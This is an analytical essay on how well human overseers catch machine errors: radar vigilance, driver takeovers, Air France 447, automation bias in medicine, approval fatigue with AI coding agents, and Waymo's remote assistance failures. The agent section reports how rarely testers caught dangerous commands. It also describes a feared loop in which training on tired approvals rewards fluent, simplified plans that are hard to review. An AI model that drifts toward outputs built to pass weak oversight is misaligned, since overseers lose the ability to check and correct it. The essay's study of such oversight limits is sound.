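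## Whether people do better in the cases handed to them

Even a well-timed request for help improves the outcome only if the person does better than the machine in the cases it hands over. The person needs to be paying attention, have enough time, form a judgement that doesn't simply copy the machine's, and be right more often than the machine. Researchers have measured all of these, but mostly in people who watch dials, drive in simulators or read medical scans.

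### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed targets. *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948) describes his test, in which people watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one small step per second. Twelve times each half hour, or once in every 150 movements, the pointer jumped twice as far, and they had to press a key. People missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each of the next three half hours.

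People who rested for half an hour after each half hour of watching kept up their performance, and people who learned after each jump whether they had caught it mostly did too. A delivery company could provide similar rest with short shifts. Feedback is harder to provide because nobody can tell an operator about a hazard that everyone missed.

Mackworth's volunteers had 24 jumps an hour to catch, while someone supervising a good robot may wait weeks for a real emergency. The operator might still do better than the volunteers because a street is more interesting than a blank dial, but the safety driver in Tempe watched television instead of the road.

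Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of automation* (1983) explains why better machines can make the person's job harder. Designers who regard people as unreliable automate whatever they can, which leaves the operator to do the tasks they can't automate, monitor the machine, and take over when it fails. Mackworth's result suggests that the operator will miss more the longer the monitoring lasts. And if engineers installed the computer because it decides faster and from more data than a person can, the operator can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

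Operators' manual skill fades without practice, as does their ability to recall how the process behaves. To take over, they also need to know what state the process is in. Bainbridge noted that operators in manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to a sudden alarm has no time to do this. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need an operator to intervene, may need the largest investment in operator training.

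She also warned that the first people to supervise an automated plant rely on skills from their earlier manual work, which their successors won't have. A delivery company that hires former couriers as its first operators will benefit from what they know about pavements, but it may not notice how much it relied on that knowledge until it hires operators who have only watched robots.

### Taking back the wheel

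Takeover time is the time between a car's request and the driver's first action to resume control. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking away from the road. They responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the request came with a sound or vibration, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment.

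The average of 2.7 seconds is a poor basis for a safety case. The studies' averages had a standard deviation of about 1.5 seconds, which doesn't include the differences between drivers within each study. Zhang and colleagues also found that conditions with a longer average had a wider spread, so drivers are hardest to predict in the conditions where they are slowest on average.

In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to resume control when nothing urgent was happening.

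| Before the request, the driver was | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 2.0 seconds | 4.6 seconds | 25.8 seconds |
| Reading | 3.2 seconds | 6.1 seconds | 21.0 seconds |

At 130 kilometres per hour, the fastest of these drivers would travel about 70 metres before resuming control and the slowest about 930 metres. The takeovers were not urgent, so the slow times partly reflect drivers sensibly checking their surroundings first. But under UN Regulation No. 157, a car may begin to stop by itself 10 seconds after it issues a takeover request, and the slowest driver in each group would not yet have resumed control by then.

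Drivers can also take back the wheel before they are ready to drive well. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again after automated driving. A test that measures only the time until the driver touches the wheel therefore misses most of the period when the driver is likely to make mistakes.

### Air France Flight 447

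Airline pilots train far more than drivers do, and a cruising aircraft has several miles of height in which to recover. Flight 447 is the best-known case of an aircraft handing control to a trained crew that then failed. Cummings attributed the crash to the pilots, while Elish pointed to a certificate that did not cover the pilots' job. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

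The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people on board. The three pilots had more than 20,000 flying hours between them. At about 2:02 a.m. the captain went to rest, leaving the aircraft to the two co-pilots. The co-pilot flying, in the right-hand seat, was 32 and had 2,936 hours, and his colleague was 37 and had 6,547. They expected some turbulence and turned slightly left, probably to avoid weather shown on the radar.

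The autopilot disconnected at 2:10:05, probably because ice crystals had blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The automatic thrust disconnected next, and the co-pilot in the right-hand seat said "I have the controls". The speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60, and the flight computers switched to a mode with fewer protections against pilot error.

The aircraft was still flying normally, so the crew mainly had to hold its pitch and thrust steady until the readings came back. Instead, the co-pilot moved his stick almost fully from side to side and pulled it back, raising the nose to 11 degrees within ten seconds. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. His colleague noticed that they had lost the speed readings, read out the warning messages in no clear order and asked him several times to descend. The co-pilot lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing.

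The left-hand speed display was correct again after 29 seconds. From 2:10:51, 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and pilots recover by lowering the nose. The co-pilot set full thrust and kept raising the nose. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet, then began to fall.

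At 2:11:37 the other co-pilot took control, but the first took it back almost immediately, and neither announced the change. The captain returned about five seconds later. By then the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute, and its angle to the airflow was so extreme that the computers treated the speed readings as invalid, which stopped the stall warning. When the co-pilot did lower the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning started again. None of the three diagnosed the stall. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the handover.

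Several of Bainbridge's points apply here. The co-pilot who was flying had logged 368 hours in the previous six months but only 16 landings and 18 take-offs, and on long flights the autopilot does most of the flying in between. According to his training record, he had practised for unreliable airspeed in a simulator that winter, but his listed stall exercises dated from his training on a different Airbus in 2004. He had to take over at night, with false readings, from an autopilot that disconnected because it lacked the same information he did. British nuclear inspectors normally give no credit for human action in the first half hour of a fault, so by their standard nobody should have relied on him to respond.

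Other A330 and A340 crews had lost their airspeed readings in cruise and landed safely, so the accident isn't evidence that pilots usually fail in this situation. But it shows that someone's hours of experience can be a poor predictor of how they will handle a rare event.

In May 2026, the Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of involuntary manslaughter over the 2009 Rio-Paris crash, overturning their 2023 acquittal (Claims Journal, *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash*, 2026). The court called the accident a "foretold catastrophe" because the risks of iced tubes and inadequate training were already known (Airways, *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*). It fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Air France said it would appeal (Statement, *Air France and Airbus Found Guilty over Fatal 2009 Rio Crash*, 2026). The verdict is compatible with the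 BEA's finding that the crew's actions led to the stall, because a company can be responsible for giving people a task they are likely to fail.

### Following the machine's advice

Even a person with plenty of time can simply repeat the machine's answer. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* divides the errors that automation bias causes into errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them.

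The clearest measurement of the first kind comes from a breast-screening experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

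| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right after bad advice. The experiment compared good advice with bad, so it doesn't show how these radiologists would have done without advice. The AI was fictitious and wrong far more often than real systems are, and no patient depended on the result.

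Errors of omission matter more for an operator who waits for alerts. Sánchez also describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 39 percent with the prompts and 71 percent without them. As a second check, the readers would have reduced the number of missed cancers by a factor of 3.4 without the prompts, but only 1.6 with them. The study is small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors.

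Warning people about the problem doesn't remove it. Sánchez and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* both describe a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases and could consult GPT-4o. Half received suggestions with serious errors inserted in three of the cases. About 70 percent of physicians chose to consult GPT-4o. According to the trial's 2025 preprint, those who received the flawed advice scored about 14 percentage points lower after adjustment. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show how much worse untrained physicians would have done.

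*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI support raised the probability of a correct decision by a factor of ten, while incorrect support pushed accuracy well below the unaided level. The tenfold figure presumably refers to odds, since a probability above 10 percent cannot rise tenfold. Whether such support helps overall depends on how often it is wrong, and the machine is most likely to be wrong in the cases it hands over to people.

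This weakness isn't specific to advice from machines. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that physicians in real clinics had copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes, and a classifier could barely distinguish their notes from those of physicians without the chatbot. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the physicians caught the chatbot's mistakes.

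Even an attentive overseer cannot catch some failures. Hundreds of American hospitals deployed a model from the company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. When independent researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and 88 percent of its alerts were false. Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how well a model performs across a population.

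### Approving what an agent does

AI agents that write and run code provide much more data on human approval than robots do, because some of them ask permission many times an hour. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper, makes the central claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to pursue their own goal while judging a long, fast stream of plans, tool calls and results, and they start to approve requests without reading them closely. People in the industry call this approval fatigue.

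*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the coding agent Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission requests. Most of the commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this figure alone proves little. Anthropic therefore paid 1,053 people to test the agent and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its auto mode, in which a separate AI classifier blocks risky actions without asking the user. The published totals are enough to calculate how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

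| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |

People refused 15 percent of the dangerous commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5 percent of those it allowed. Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have cut the number of missed commands only from 116 to 110. If people's errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The 5 percent figure is a rare direct measurement of the share of a machine's mistakes that a person catches.

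Anthropic was justifying a change to its own product, and the testers may have been careless because they had no code of their own to protect. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3 percent contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

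People seem to think harder about some requests than others. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 percent of individual commands. Many of those rejections are probably about taste rather than danger, but they show that people read the plans. A delivery company could similarly have its operators approve a vehicle's route across a building site once instead of approving each turn.

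Experienced users also choose to move from approving actions (in the loop) to watching them (on the loop). The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, citing an earlier Anthropic study, reports that new users let the agent run without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, this rises to more than 40 percent with experience, while the share of turns in which users interrupt the agent rises from 5 to 9 percent. Experienced users may be using their attention better.

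Mitchell and colleagues worry about a longer-term effect of training an agent on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds fluent, the training rewards confident summaries and simplified plans. Those make careful review harder, so the next round of approvals is even less reliable as a training signal. A developer could plausibly create this loop without intending to. However, Mitchell and colleagues present no new data, and Anthropic's results concern fatigue within one session, not a lasting decline in the person.

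### Skills that fade

The best direct evidence of lasting decline comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced an AI detection aid. Sánchez reports that 19 experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after it.

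The doctors still had their medical knowledge after three months, but they may have come to rely on the software to show them where to look. Differences in the patients or the season could also explain some of the drop, since the examinations were not assigned at random. No one has shown how long the drop lasts.

In a randomised trial of 685 patients, using the same technology raised the detection rate from 40.4 to 54.8 percent. If a hospital gained those 14.4 points with the aid and lost 6 points without it, patients would be worse off on average only if the aid were unavailable for more than about 70 percent of examinations. This is a rough estimate because the two studies had different patients. Loss of skill is therefore a weak reason to avoid the aid, but a stronger reason not to assume that doctors will perform as well as they used to when it fails. A safety case for robots would make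 the same mistake if it relied on measurements of operators taken before the robots arrived.

### People and machines together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023 to test whether people and AI together do better than the better of the two alone. On average, the combination did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone.

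The average matters less here than whether the people or the AI were better at the task. Adding the AI improved people's results by 0.46 standard deviations when the people were better, but adding people lowered the AI's results by 0.54 when the AI was better. This is probably because people who know a task well can tell when to ignore the AI, while people who know it less well overrule it at the wrong times.

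The comparison sets a high standard because it requires knowing beforehand whether the person or the machine is better. A hospital that doesn't know might still reasonably combine them. Most of the experiments also gave people every case, whereas a handover gives them only the cases where the machine's confidence is low. The results fit the handover rule, but they don't show how often the person is the better choice.

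More recent trials in medicine have had mixed results. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Sánchez reports that physicians with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent, barely above the 74 percent of those without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports that a later trial of GPT-4 in patient care tasks found a modest improvement.

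The best result for combining radiologists with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial with 105,934 women. Normally, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk and sent most of them to one radiologist and the riskiest to two. It also marked suspicious areas.

| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
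| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers detected | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists also did 44 percent less reading. The trial is strong evidence that a machine can direct people's attention to the cases where it helps most, although the difference in the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, and the trial didn't measure deaths. A person read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that people could safely read only the cases the machine flags.

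Sánchez suggests that AI helps people most when its output is easy to check. A radiologist can look at a marked area in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. No trial has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, a robot at a trench would get better help by outlining the planks and asking whether they look solid than by presenting a finished detour.

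### The hardest cases

Those who argue for keeping people in charge expect people to do best on cases too unusual for any procedure. Microsoft tested something close to this in a study published in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent. The system's lead was larger on the harder cases, the opposite of what one would expect from Cummings's diagram.

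Handing the system's doubtful cases to these physicians could easily make results worse. Suppose the system would get 17 of 100 very hard cases wrong if it answered them all, and it hands over the 20 it is least sure about. If 9 of the 17 errors are among those 20, the system would have got the other 11 right. At their average rate, the physicians would get about 7 of the 20 right, so the total correct would fall from 83 to 79. The handover helps only if at least 13 of the 17 errors are among the 20 cases, or if the physicians do much better than usual on those cases. They might, but their average score doesn't measure that.

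These cases test one kind of difficulty very well, in which the diagnosis is rare, the clues are scattered, and the doctor has to choose what to ask next. But each case has a known answer, and somebody has written up the findings that lead to it. In a real clinic, a patient may forget to mention a medicine, a laboratory may mix up two samples, or the illness may be one that nobody has described. Like the robot at the tarpaulin, the system would then be reasoning well from a wrong picture of the situation. Physicians can at least look at the patient and notice that the results don't fit, though the study gives no figure for how often they would.

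The study therefore removes one common reason for a handover, that the case is rare or complicated. The remaining reason, as in the off-switch results, is that the person may know something the machine doesn't, so a generalist with the same written record as the machine is probably the wrong person to ask. People can get even a simple question about something in plain view wrong, as when a remote worker in Austin who was helping a Waymo car misjudged a stopped school bus.

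### How much training, breaks and better displays help

Defenders of human oversight reply that most of these experiments put people in badly designed jobs. Mitchell and colleagues list many improvements, including breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI, and interfaces that make people record their own view before they see the AI's output. They argue for combining several because no single one is enough. A few have measured effects.

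The most encouraging recent result came from a better display of the AI's advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 AI-trained physicians six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, along with a traffic light and a score for each recommendation. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half of the 14-point loss that flawed advice caused in the earlier trial of 44 physicians, although the two trials aren't directly comparable.

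The traffic light was based on the average rating of three other language models, so part of the gain came from those models checking the first one. This works when they can spot the error. If all the models made the same mistake, the light would be green, and the physician would have more reason to trust the wrong answer.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can raise trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. According to Mitchell and colleagues, early evidence suggests that users like systems less when the design reduces their overreliance, so a company that chooses its interface by customer satisfaction may reject the safer design.

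In Anthropic's experiment, testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. If a company kept every session short, people would catch about three times the share of dangerous commands that they catch late in a long session, but they would still miss about five out of six. Fatigue therefore explains only part of the problem, and the rest probably comes from asking people to look for something they have almost never seen happen.

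## Whether a few remote operators can support many vehicles

Short sessions and fresh attention help only if enough people are on duty when requests arrive. Driverless taxis are the best-documented live case of a few remote staff supporting many vehicles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote staff were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person for every 43 vehicles.

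### What a remote assistant does

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven American companies how their remote staff work, and his office published all seven replies. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) is the reply from Aurora, which runs driverless lorries.

Waymo's remote staff, whom it calls agents, don't watch the cars. According to Waymo's reply, a car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if it could confidently continue alone. Some requests are trivial, such as checking whether the cabin is clean, while others are for a path around an obstacle. The car keeps driving or waiting under its own control in the meantime, and usually resolves the question before an agent answers.

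The agent sees roughly what the vehicle's sensors detect. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, gives its staff a tool that presents what the car's sensors pick up, including sound, and the car's planned next move. Motional's agents get feeds from the exterior cameras and sensors but not from the cabin. When a Motional car encounters unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, it stops and sends the agent a proposed plan. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blockage.

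A remote agent's advice can change where the car goes, but the car's own software decides whether and when to follow it. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo also has a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 miles per hour to get off a fast road. By February 2026, nobody had used the tool outside training.

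Tesla goes further. Its remote staff may drive a car directly as a last resort, at up to 10 miles per hour.

A person is in the loop when a car waits at a junction until a remote agent confirms that it may cross, but not when the car proceeds without the agent's answer. A waiting car is stuck for as long as the agent is busy.

### What the companies disclosed

Markey's office got the figures below from the replies and later correspondence. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the vehicle and the remote worker.

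| Company | Remote staff may | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Advise | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a manoeuvre | 100 to 140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 to the agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Advise, or drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Advise | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
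| Zoox | Advise | At worst 333 |

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, drew five main findings from seven companies' answers. All seven refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help. Only Waymo uses staff overseas, with about half its agents in the Philippines. It is also the only one where a large share of staff hold no US driving licence. Delays vary widely, and no federal standard limits them. Every company claimed that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the senator's office doubted this after an incident in Austin.

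The reported delays matter less than the attention they received suggests. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but this is less relevant to an agent who advises a stationary car and doesn't steer it. The figure is most relevant to Tesla, which allows remote driving and didn't report its delay. At Tesla's 10 mile-per-hour limit for remote driving, a car travels about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

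At the other companies, waiting for a person takes far longer than transmitting the signal. Waymo says only that the average time from request to advice is "a matter of seconds", including the time the agent takes to read and reply, and does not give a worst-case time.

Waymo treats its request rates and its ratio of agents to vehicles as trade secrets. The missing request rates are the more serious gap, because nobody can work out how many agents a fleet needs without them. Waymo objects that the raw number would mislead, since cars resolve most requests unaided. That is a fair reason to publish a more informative number, such as how often a car has to stand still until someone answers.

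### The queue on an ordinary day

If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, one agent can answer 120 requests an hour and 70 agents can answer 8,400, or 2.8 an hour for each of 3,000 cars. The 30 seconds is an assumption, as are the conditions that all the cars are on the road and that any agent can take any request. The last assumption tends to overstate capacity, because Waymo certifies agents separately for each type of request.

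If every car sends one request an hour, at random times, about 25 agents are busy on average, with a standard deviation of 5 (the square root of 25). All 70 would be busy only if the number rose nine standard deviations above its average, which in practice never happens. Even at two requests per car per hour, an average of 50 agents would be busy and few cars would have to wait.

At six requests per car per hour, the agents receive 18,000 requests an hour, more than twice what they can handle, and the backlog at first grows by 160 requests a minute. If each car stands still until it gets its answer, the backlog eventually levels off, because waiting cars send no new requests. About 1,600 cars are then stationary and 1,400 are driving, since 1,400 cars send the 8,400 requests an hour that the agents can answer. On average, each car would drive for 10 minutes, then stand for about 11.

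The number of cars blocking the road rises abruptly as requests for help increase. A fleet can go from one request per car to two with hardly anyone noticing, but have half its cars blocking the road when requests reach six per car.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On the Saturday before Christmas, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm before crossing. Waymo (2026) described the evening in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services. SFMTA and the city's emergency, fire and police departments gave their account in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

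| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable problems |
| 2:20 p.m. | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| 5:00 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out, meets a disabled Waymo car and arrives 40 minutes late |
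| 5:32 p.m. | Firefighters set out for a fire near Grant Avenue, where a Waymo car blocks one of their units |
| 5:53 p.m. | A dispatcher trying to get that car moved is still on hold with Waymo |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stationary cars |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. A car could stop more than once, and ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so some news reports were wrong to describe them as 1,500 stalled cars. In more than 96 percent of the stops, the car drove off by itself. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo's crews or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, and that emergency workers moved two more.

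The phone line for emergency services backed up as well. City dispatchers called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent a total of 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line. One dispatcher stayed on for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

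SFMTA counted 42 incidents involving driverless cars that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked a bus or tram, in one case for 41 minutes. The agency considers this an undercount because its staff were too busy to write reports. It also admits that the effects of the power cut are hard to separate from those of the cars.

Waymo's low crash rate doesn't include harms like holding up an ambulance for 40 minutes. These cars also hadn't reached a minimal risk condition in any useful sense. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a pause in a live traffic lane shouldn't count as one. If a car would stop there until a person answered, he would arguably put it in a lower class of automation, one that depends on human backup.

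### Why averages fail

The favorable figures for an ordinary day depend on the cars' requests being unrelated. One car meets a badly parked van, another meets a burst water main, and the agents deal with them in turn. A power cut makes hundreds of cars ask for help at once, so the company can't use average demand on previous Saturdays to decide how many agents it needs.

Growth can make this worse. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000. If each car made one unrelated request per hour, about 167 agents would be busy on average, with a standard deviation of 13. The company could keep the same nine-standard-deviation margin with about 283 agents, or one for every 71 cars instead of every 43. But in a shared emergency, those agents could answer only 1.7 requests per car per hour, compared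 with 2.8 today.

Better software has a similar effect. Waymo says its cars need help less often per mile than they used to and that it will adjust staffing accordingly. If the software removes the scattered, everyday requests first, the company will need fewer agents on a normal day, and a larger share of the remaining requests may come from events that affect many cars at once.

However, the simple queue doesn't fully explain what happened during the blackout. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. If each crossing had taken an agent 30 seconds, 70 agents could have handled 7,000 in 50 minutes. Even if all the crossings had fallen within one hour, the agents could have handled 8,400 requests in that time, leaving some capacity for other cities.

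So at least one of the generous assumptions must have been wrong. The requests may have arrived within a few minutes of each other, taken much longer than 30 seconds in heavy traffic, or needed agents with a particular certificate. There may also have been fewer agents on duty in December than in February. For example, 20 suitable agents taking two minutes per request could have handled 600 requests an hour. The count of crossings also leaves out cars that sent a request but never got across.

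Smith suggests another cause, which he calls speculation. He has seen poor systems for sorting and assigning requests elsewhere in the industry, and thinks they can make delays compound beyond what a staff shortage would cause. Photographs from the blackout showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis. Clearing the second car in such a line achieves nothing until someone clears the first, and a system that treats each car separately won't put the requests in the right order.

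### Waymo's defence and its fixes

Waymo argues that its cars recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases and that it had never faced an outage on that scale. Waymo introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, when it wanted to be especially cautious, and they had worked during smaller outages.

Waymo has since given staff a way to mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there need fewer confirmations. It has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dead traffic lights. At a city hearing in March 2026, its representatives apologised for communication failures and said they had improved staffing for major incidents, but they gave no numbers and declined to say how long the company's cars had obstructed traffic. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says Waymo has also created a system for ranking urgent problems.

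Marking the region is the better of the two fixes because it reduces the number of requests, which is cheaper than hiring enough agents to answer them. It removes a human check from each crossing, but 7,000 successful crossings suggest that the check was rarely essential. However, it addresses only the cause that has already occurred. An earthquake or a flood would prompt different requests, and an alert designed for traffic lights might not cover them. If the mobile network also failed, agents could not answer any requests.

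As a more general safeguard, Zoox says it monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if necessary, adds people or takes robotaxis out of service. In the example with six requests per car, a company would have to cut its active fleet to 1,400 cars to keep up. Cutting the fleet early matters because a car that is still moving can park itself. Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge began, when many cars were already stuck.

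Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on self-driving car safety, attributed the robotaxi stalls during the blackout to an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* quotes his reasoning: "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem." This seems right, although the distinction is less sharp than it sounds. The software determined when a car requested help and what it did while waiting, the company determined how many people would be there to answer, and neither decision was obviously unsafe on its own.

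Missy Cummings also cited the blackout as a reason to regulate remote operations, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025).

### Austin, 12 January 2026

In an Austin incident, an agent was available and answered, but the answer was wrong, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

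At about 7:55 on a clear, dry morning, a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms were out, so Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it.

The Waymo car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car drove past in the lane to its right. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then replied "No". The Waymo car moved off and passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hit.

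The car had behaved correctly until it received help. In terms of the handover rule, the person in this case was more likely to err than the machine, or at least than a machine that stayed where it was. Five human drivers also broke the law at the same bus, so the episode hardly shows that people in general would have done better.

Markey's office asked whether the agent held a US licence and whether a slow connection had given the agent an outdated picture. The NTSB answers neither question in its account, but the agent was in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't be the explanation. A delay of a fraction of a second is also unlikely to be the reason, because the bus and the Waymo car were both standing still. The NTSB doesn't say what the agent could see, how long the answer took or how many other requests were waiting. Waymo measures its agents on both correctness and handling time, which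 could conflict when requests queue up.

The incident also shows a limit to the promise that a car will reject bad advice. A car can reject a suggested path if its sensors detect a cyclist there, but it is much harder for the car to reject the answer to a factual question that it asked because it was unsure. Once the agent answered "No," the car treated the rule about school buses as inapplicable, and with nothing in its path, it had no other reason to wait.

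A safer design would treat the two possible errors differently, because a mistaken "no" sends the car past children who may be crossing, while a mistaken "yes" keeps an empty car standing for perhaps a minute. Waymo could let a single agent keep the car stopped but require a second agent's agreement, or a change in the bus's lights, before the car moves. Waiting for the lights to change looks like the better rule, because asking a second agent would lengthen the queue and the second agent might make the same mistake.

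### A recall that didn't settle the matter

Waymo had already recalled its software over a different fault involving school buses. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, traces that fault to a software release of August 2025. Cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and moved off again to clear the road. Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November 2025, almost two months before the agent in Michigan answered "No".

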